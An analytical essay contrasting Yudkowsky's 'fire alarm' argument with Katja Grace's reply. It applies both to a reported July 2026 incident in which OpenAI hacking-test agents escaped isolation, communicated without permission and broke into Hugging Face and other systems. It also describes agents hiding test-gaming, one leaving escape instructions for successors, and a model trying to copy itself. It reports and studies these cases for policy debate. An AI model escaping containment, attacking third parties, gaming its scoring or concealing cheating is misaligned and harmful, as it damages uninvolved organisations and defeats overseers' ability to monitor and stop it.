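Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published his fire alarm essay in 2017. He points out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke from under a door. He couldn't remember ever leaving a building for an alarm and finding a real fire. Yet people who hesitate over smoke will walk out for an alarm. He argues that this is because an alarm creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about it, knows that the others know, and so on. Nobody then looks foolish for leaving.

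Some invented numbers show how weaker evidence can have a stronger effect. Smoke means a 5% chance of fire, and an alarm means a 1% chance. A person loses 1,000 points for staying in a burning building, 2 for the time wasted by leaving, and 60 for looking foolish.

| Situation | Expected loss from staying | Cost of leaving | Does the person leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke, alone | 50 | 2 | Yes |
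| Smoke, with others | 50 | 62 | No |
| Alarm, with others | 10 | 2 | Yes |

The same person is equally unsure about the fire in both rows but leaves in the first. Uncertainty therefore doesn't explain why they stay in the second, though they may well give it as the reason. Yudkowsky thinks people make this mistake about AI when they say they're too uncertain about its timing to act. He suggests imagining that everyone agreed on the odds and on the right response. If acting would then feel easy, uncertainty about the timing isn't what is stopping people.

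He expects no sign of AGI to work like the alarm, because people will always be able to argue about what it means. By the selection argument from the chess case, an early success may only show that the task was easy. He also argues that AI researchers had chosen signs that would come too late. Some had written that they would believe AGI was near when they could see how to build it with their current tools, or when their work stopped feeling hard. But a leading laboratory pays people to do what is still hard, so their work will feel hard until AGI is built.

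He also argues that the timing depends on the few people who know most. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. If they couldn't predict these breakthroughs, people outside the leading project had even less chance. Unreleased models make this problem worse in AI, since outsiders can't examine the strongest systems.

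Yudkowsky accepts that two famous examples don't show that experts usually make such mistakes, and that plenty of people who said "fifty years" were right. He argues that being fifty years away and being two years away can feel the same to the person making the estimate. Someone rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1 should expect before every roll, including the last, to need 20 more. AI progress is less random than a die, because researchers can track it on a common scale of ability, but such a scale doesn't determine which score counts as AGI.

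At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of prominent AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, a test of common sense in reading sentences. A breakthrough on the test a few months later fell short of 80%, so the prediction still held. Yudkowsky cared more about the silence, which suggested to him that the panel's confidence about distant dates didn't come from any worked-out model.

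Yudkowsky concludes that anyone who waits for a clear sign will wait too long. He adds a "law of continued failure", under which an institution incompetent enough to mishandle the early signs will mishandle the next one too, because one shock doesn't make it competent. This may be the easiest part of the essay to test. The claim about alarms is harder to test because it concerns signs that AGI is close. He didn't claim that people would ignore an AI system that had already attacked somebody.

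### Grace's reply

Katja Grace (2021), writing for the research project AI Impacts, agrees that people hide their fear, but doubts that alarms get them out of buildings. In the filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the people surrounded by actors stayed even though a fire alarm was also ringing. In another video, people who heard an alarm waited for somebody to tell them what to do. She also collected a month of posts by people ignoring alarms in airports, hospitals and their own homes.

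Grace also cites the 1979 fire in a Woolworths store, which killed ten people, all in the restaurant. Some customers reportedly wanted to finish their meals or pay first. She cautions that the alarm may have come too late to help them. The posts are also weak evidence, since people are more likely to write about ignoring an alarm than about walking outside.

She has a better argument against the idea of common knowledge. If people sometimes ignore alarms, you can't be sure when you hear one that the others think it's acceptable to leave, and they can't be sure that you do. Common knowledge requires that certainty at every level, so occasional failures can prevent it even when an alarm usually works.

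Grace suggests that an alarm helps in a more modest way, by giving a cautious person something to point to. If she got up because she smelled smoke, her housemates might think she was being silly, but they could hardly object to her checking after an alarm. A published capability threshold could help in the same way, without requiring everyone to agree. An engineer who wants to stop a test could say that the model has passed the limit, without having to defend a feeling of dread.

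In her account, concern about a danger usually builds gradually. Evidence accumulates, people argue, and a few risk embarrassment by speaking first, which makes it easier for others to do the same. People came to accept that the world is round, for example, without any single event that settled it for everyone. This process is slower when people are being watched, but it still happens.

Grace and Yudkowsky both think that the fear of looking foolish makes people too calm, and that individuals should correct for this rather than wait for certainty. Grace doesn't predict that an alarm will come, and she admits that gradual persuasion may be too slow for AI. But Yudkowsky expects people to stay in much the same state of doubt until very near the end, while Grace expects concern and action to grow with the evidence.

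### Who noticed the break-in

During internal tests of their hacking ability in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates below. The source for the 17 July contact is Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

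| Date | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent communicating without permission, and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't |
| 4–5 July | Agent activity causes an outage, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| By 8 July | OpenAI fixes the faults it has found and restarts the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which then shuts them out |
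| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility |

About eight weeks passed between the first sighting and OpenAI's disclosure. The victim noticed within days, while the company running the agents took about a week longer and at first thought it might also be a victim.

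As in the smoke experiment, people seem to have seen warning signs in May and not acted on them. The leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know about the agents' unauthorised communication or understand its significance, and OpenAI says it is still reviewing why. Diffusion of responsibility seems a more likely explanation than embarrassment. Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that anyone kept quiet out of embarrassment, and the company afterwards wrote clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run.

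OpenAI had also not switched on its monitoring of the agents' written reasoning for these tests. It says that its present system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably too favorable, because OpenAI had improved the system using what the investigation found. Still, it suggests that the agents' written reasoning contained warning signs before the break-in.

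The company then built something close to a real fire alarm. For the most severe alerts, the people on call should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Developers used a similar rule for biological weapons, "act unless a crossing is ruled out". The new rule also makes stopping an expensive test much less embarrassing, because the engineer is only following instructions.

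Hugging Face made a similar change after the break-in, which began on a Saturday. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company promised alerts that would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. It also reported the attack to law enforcement.

OpenAI told the public within a day of making the connection, but the details took longer to come out. Three days after the announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that neither company had given the exact date of the attack, and that executives elsewhere in AI were demanding more information. OpenAI published its full report on 26 August, but more came out afterwards. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, independent researchers revealed on 4 September that OpenAI agents had made about 17,000 edits to a little-known German programming wiki in May and June. A week later, OpenAI confirmed another early attack,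 on the software service RubyGems, but said the agents had carried out only "benign tasks" there.

### Warning shot, singularity or ordinary failure

OpenAI described the break-in in more serious terms as it learned more. When OpenAI (2026) first accepted responsibility, it called the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident" and wrote mostly about security. Five weeks later, it called the break-in a "warning shot" for the company and the world, and said the abilities of today's models made a loss of control possible.

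Safety researchers had taken that view from the start. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, told Fortune (2026) that the attack should be a wake-up call about losing control of AI. No human had been in the loop, nobody had intended the attack, and it had done real harm. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz quotes the economist Paul Novosad as saying that people had enjoyed mocking the doomers' bad predictions, but that this event had gone almost exactly as the doomers predicted.

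Others doubted that the break-in was much of an event. On 23 July, Willison (2026) shared a commentary under a headline that presented it as either the first runaway AI agent or a very bad marketing stunt. A stunt seems unlikely, because staging a break-in at another firm would be very risky for a company. The lawsuits and official inquiries that followed make it seem even less likely.

The writer Venkatesh Rao describes a more serious dispute. At one extreme, people see the beginning of a machine civilisation, in which agents formed institutions and made sacrifices for one another. At the other, security sceptics see badly isolated software, excessive privileges and an irresponsible test. The evidence includes more than 70,000 messages and files, too many for the human investigators to read in full.

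Around the same time, Sam Altman told an interviewer that we are "in the singularity", a term for a period when AI improves too quickly for people to predict or control what happens. Elon Musk had said the same three days earlier. Such claims don't fit the sceptics' account, and the sceptics have a point, because one badly run test can't establish how fast AI is improving in general.

But "ordinary security failure" is also an incomplete explanation. It explains how the agents were able to get out, but not why they then attacked a company that had nothing to do with their task. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to join, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the software was simply following a faulty set-up. Better security would have stopped the others, but it's still worth knowing that they would take advantage of weak security.

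People who agreed that the break-in was important also used it to argue for opposite policies. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said it proved the company's long-held belief that AI safety needs openness and broad access for defenders. According to Platformer, Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to share security tools, partly out of frustration that Hugging Face had been unable to use leading American models to defend itself and had turned to Chinese ones. People who feared a loss of control concluded that developers should slow down.

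### METR's inquiry

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that they worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning. Their report is 91 pages long.

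Wijk and colleagues identified about 1,200 agents that had communicated without permission, of which about 700 joined the attack. They also found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how their test was scored, so that they could make their work look legitimate. OpenAI had said in July that its models broke in to get the answers, but the agents could already produce those. In a report published the same day as Wijk and colleagues' findings, OpenAI gave the corrected explanation. This is worse for safety, because an agent that tries to hide its cheating is harder to supervise than one that only cheats.

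However, OpenAI set the terms of the investigation. It had already deactivated the main model, so the investigators couldn't run experiments on it. The period they covered ended on 13 July, which excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. That intrusion set off the alert on 19 July, and as of September only OpenAI had given an account of it. Forlini also notes that OpenAI left out the exact instructions it had given the agents. Without them, outsiders can't judge how much of the behaviour came from how OpenAI had set the task.

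Even so, the report changed the public conversation. Platformer says alarm returned within hours of the report's publication, more than a month after the first news, and notes that OpenAI wasn't required to disclose this much. People were reacting to better evidence about a break-in they already knew about, since nothing new had happened at Hugging Face by then. Grace expects concern to grow in this way.

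### What the break-in caused

The break-in did not necessarily cause all of the many AI policy developments in the following months. A development was probably a response to the break-in if the people behind it gave that as their reason, or if it addressed something specific to the attack. If they were already working on it before 21 July, the break-in can at most have sped it up.

| Response | Date in 2026 | Link to the break-in |
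|---|---|---|
| OpenAI restricts the main model, delays training and expands monitoring | From July | Direct, though Astra's hacking ability was a second reason |
| METR and Redwood's inquiry | July–August | Direct |
| Letter from 1,386 employees of AI companies on slowing AI research | 28 July | Possible |
| Anthropic reports three break-ins by its own models | 30 July | Probable |
| AI Kill Switch Act introduced | About the end of July | Direct, but not the only reason given |
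| Senator Josh Hawley's investigation of OpenAI | 10 September | Direct |
| White House accord | 29 September | Unclear |
| California's lawsuit | 16 November | Direct |
| European Commission's planned investigations | Reported 4 December | Partly direct |

The clearest effects were inside OpenAI, which called the cost of its training delays significant. Anthropic checked 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which its models had intruded on real companies. It blamed a mistake by an outside evaluator. The AI Security Institute then reported 19 unsanctioned actions against real targets in 10 of its own 122 runs. Both disclosures came within two weeks of OpenAI's, which probably prompted the two organizations to look, although regular checks might have found the same problems eventually.

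It is harder to tell whether the break-in prompted the employees' letter, which appeared a week after OpenAI's announcement and asked the US government to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Collecting 1,386 signatures in a week is possible, but people had worried about the letter's subject, AI that speeds up its own development, long before July. The break-in may have persuaded some of them to sign.

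Members of Congress reacted unevenly. Representative Ted Lieu presented the Kill Switch Act as a response to models that had gone rogue, as OpenAI's had, or that lacked adequate guardrails. He cited two Anthropic models as examples of the second problem. When Altman visited Capitol Hill soon after the attack, a reporter asked whether Hugging Face had come up and was told "not really". Thirty House members sent OpenAI 23 questions on 10 August, and Representative Greg Casar later called its reply "insufficient". Hawley called it "reckless" to continue testing after discovering that the environment was compromised. Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders cited the attack when they announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Congress would have been very unlikely to discuss such a ban a year earlier.

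Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Outside audits would address one weakness that the July break-in exposed. But Mowshowitz reported around the end of July that the White House was circulating a draft framework for testing advanced models. Officials had probably begun the draft before they knew about OpenAI's role, so the accord may owe as much to that work as to the break-in.

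The link to California's lawsuit is much firmer, because the suit alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times (November 2026). The sightings in May could therefore matter in court. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* recounts that in a letter of 3 August, state attorneys general had already raised earlier "red flags" inside OpenAI, including an agent that had left instructions for later versions on how to escape.

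The European case is less settled. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of tests and hacked other systems, so the investigations would cover more than Hugging Face. The AI Act's research exemption may cover the main model in the attack, which OpenAI never intended to release. The Commission may be able to avoid that exemption by relying on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was less involved in the attack but did go on sale.

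A YouGov poll in September found that half of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race. Without an earlier poll with the same wording, nobody can say how much of that concern came from the July break-in.

### Which account fits better so far

Grace's account fits the months after the disclosure better. People acted even though nobody had settled what the break-in meant. A few people spoke early, investigators added evidence, other developers checked their own tests, and governments began to ask questions. The response was still growing in November and December.

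This also counts against a darker prediction Yudkowsky made in 2024, which Mowshowitz quotes. After an OpenAI model had tried to copy itself during a test, Yudkowsky said that the first report of such behaviour would come with conditions that let people dismiss it, and that by the second they would be used to ignoring it. Some people did dismiss the July break-in as a stunt, but lawmakers and regulators took it more seriously than the earlier tests, probably because it had a real victim. Scott Alexander's fear that nothing will seem scary once a real AI does it also looks overstated.

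Yudkowsky is right that people could still dispute what the sign meant, and his argument is stronger for the weeks before the attack. In terms of the experiment, the behaviour in May and June was the smoke and the break-in was a small fire. OpenAI staff saw that behaviour, had an outage in early July, and restarted the tests within days. The response to the break-in doesn't show that people would have acted on the earlier warning alone. On this reading, the events of July show that AI companies and governments react to harm, which is little comfort if the first serious harm is too large to recover from.

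His law of continued failure did badly, at least inside OpenAI. Under that law, an institution that has mishandled several warnings should rarely react strongly to the next one. OpenAI failed in May and again in early July, but then changed its monitoring, its rules for stopping tests and its training schedule at considerable cost. Those changes might still prove inadequate.

Grace's account is hard to contradict because almost any mixture of action and delay can count as concern slowly building. Testing it requires a prediction about speed. If the account is right, people should respond to the next incident sooner and on weaker evidence than they did to this one. If another team sees agents reaching the internet and the company again waits for a victim to notice, Yudkowsky's account will look better, regardless of what people say afterward.

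The larger doubt is whether either essay predicted this kind of event. Yudkowsky wrote about signs that AGI is near, whereas a break-in by specialised hacking agents is mainly evidence that a particular ability is dangerous. A government could respond perfectly to the break-in while thinking that AGI is decades away. That is good for safety, but it means the break-in leaves his claim about AGI mostly untested.

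### An incident without a threshold

OpenAI had described dangerous hacking abilities in advance, but nobody had agreed which incidents would require the world to respond. In July, AI safety writer David Manheim asked which unintended felonies by an AI agent would go too far, and whether somebody had to get hurt first. People had been asking sceptics similar questions since 2024 without getting a common answer.

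Some OpenAI staff saw warning signs in late May. Hugging Face knew about the attack by 13 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July. Outsiders could see the damage at Hugging Face before they knew who was responsible. They depended on OpenAI to learn about the agents' behaviour, and OpenAI chose what the investigators could examine.

The two companies involved responded fastest. Officials responded mainly with letters, bills, investigations and a lawsuit, and none of the major federal bills on advanced AI had become law by early December. A threshold for incidents would be easier to write than one for AGI. For example, a law could require an outside inquiry, by investigators the developer doesn't choose, whenever an AI system gains unauthorised access to another organisation's computers. The people who saw the signs in May would then have had grounds for an inquiry as soon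 as an agent gained such access, without having to persuade anyone that the agent was dangerous.
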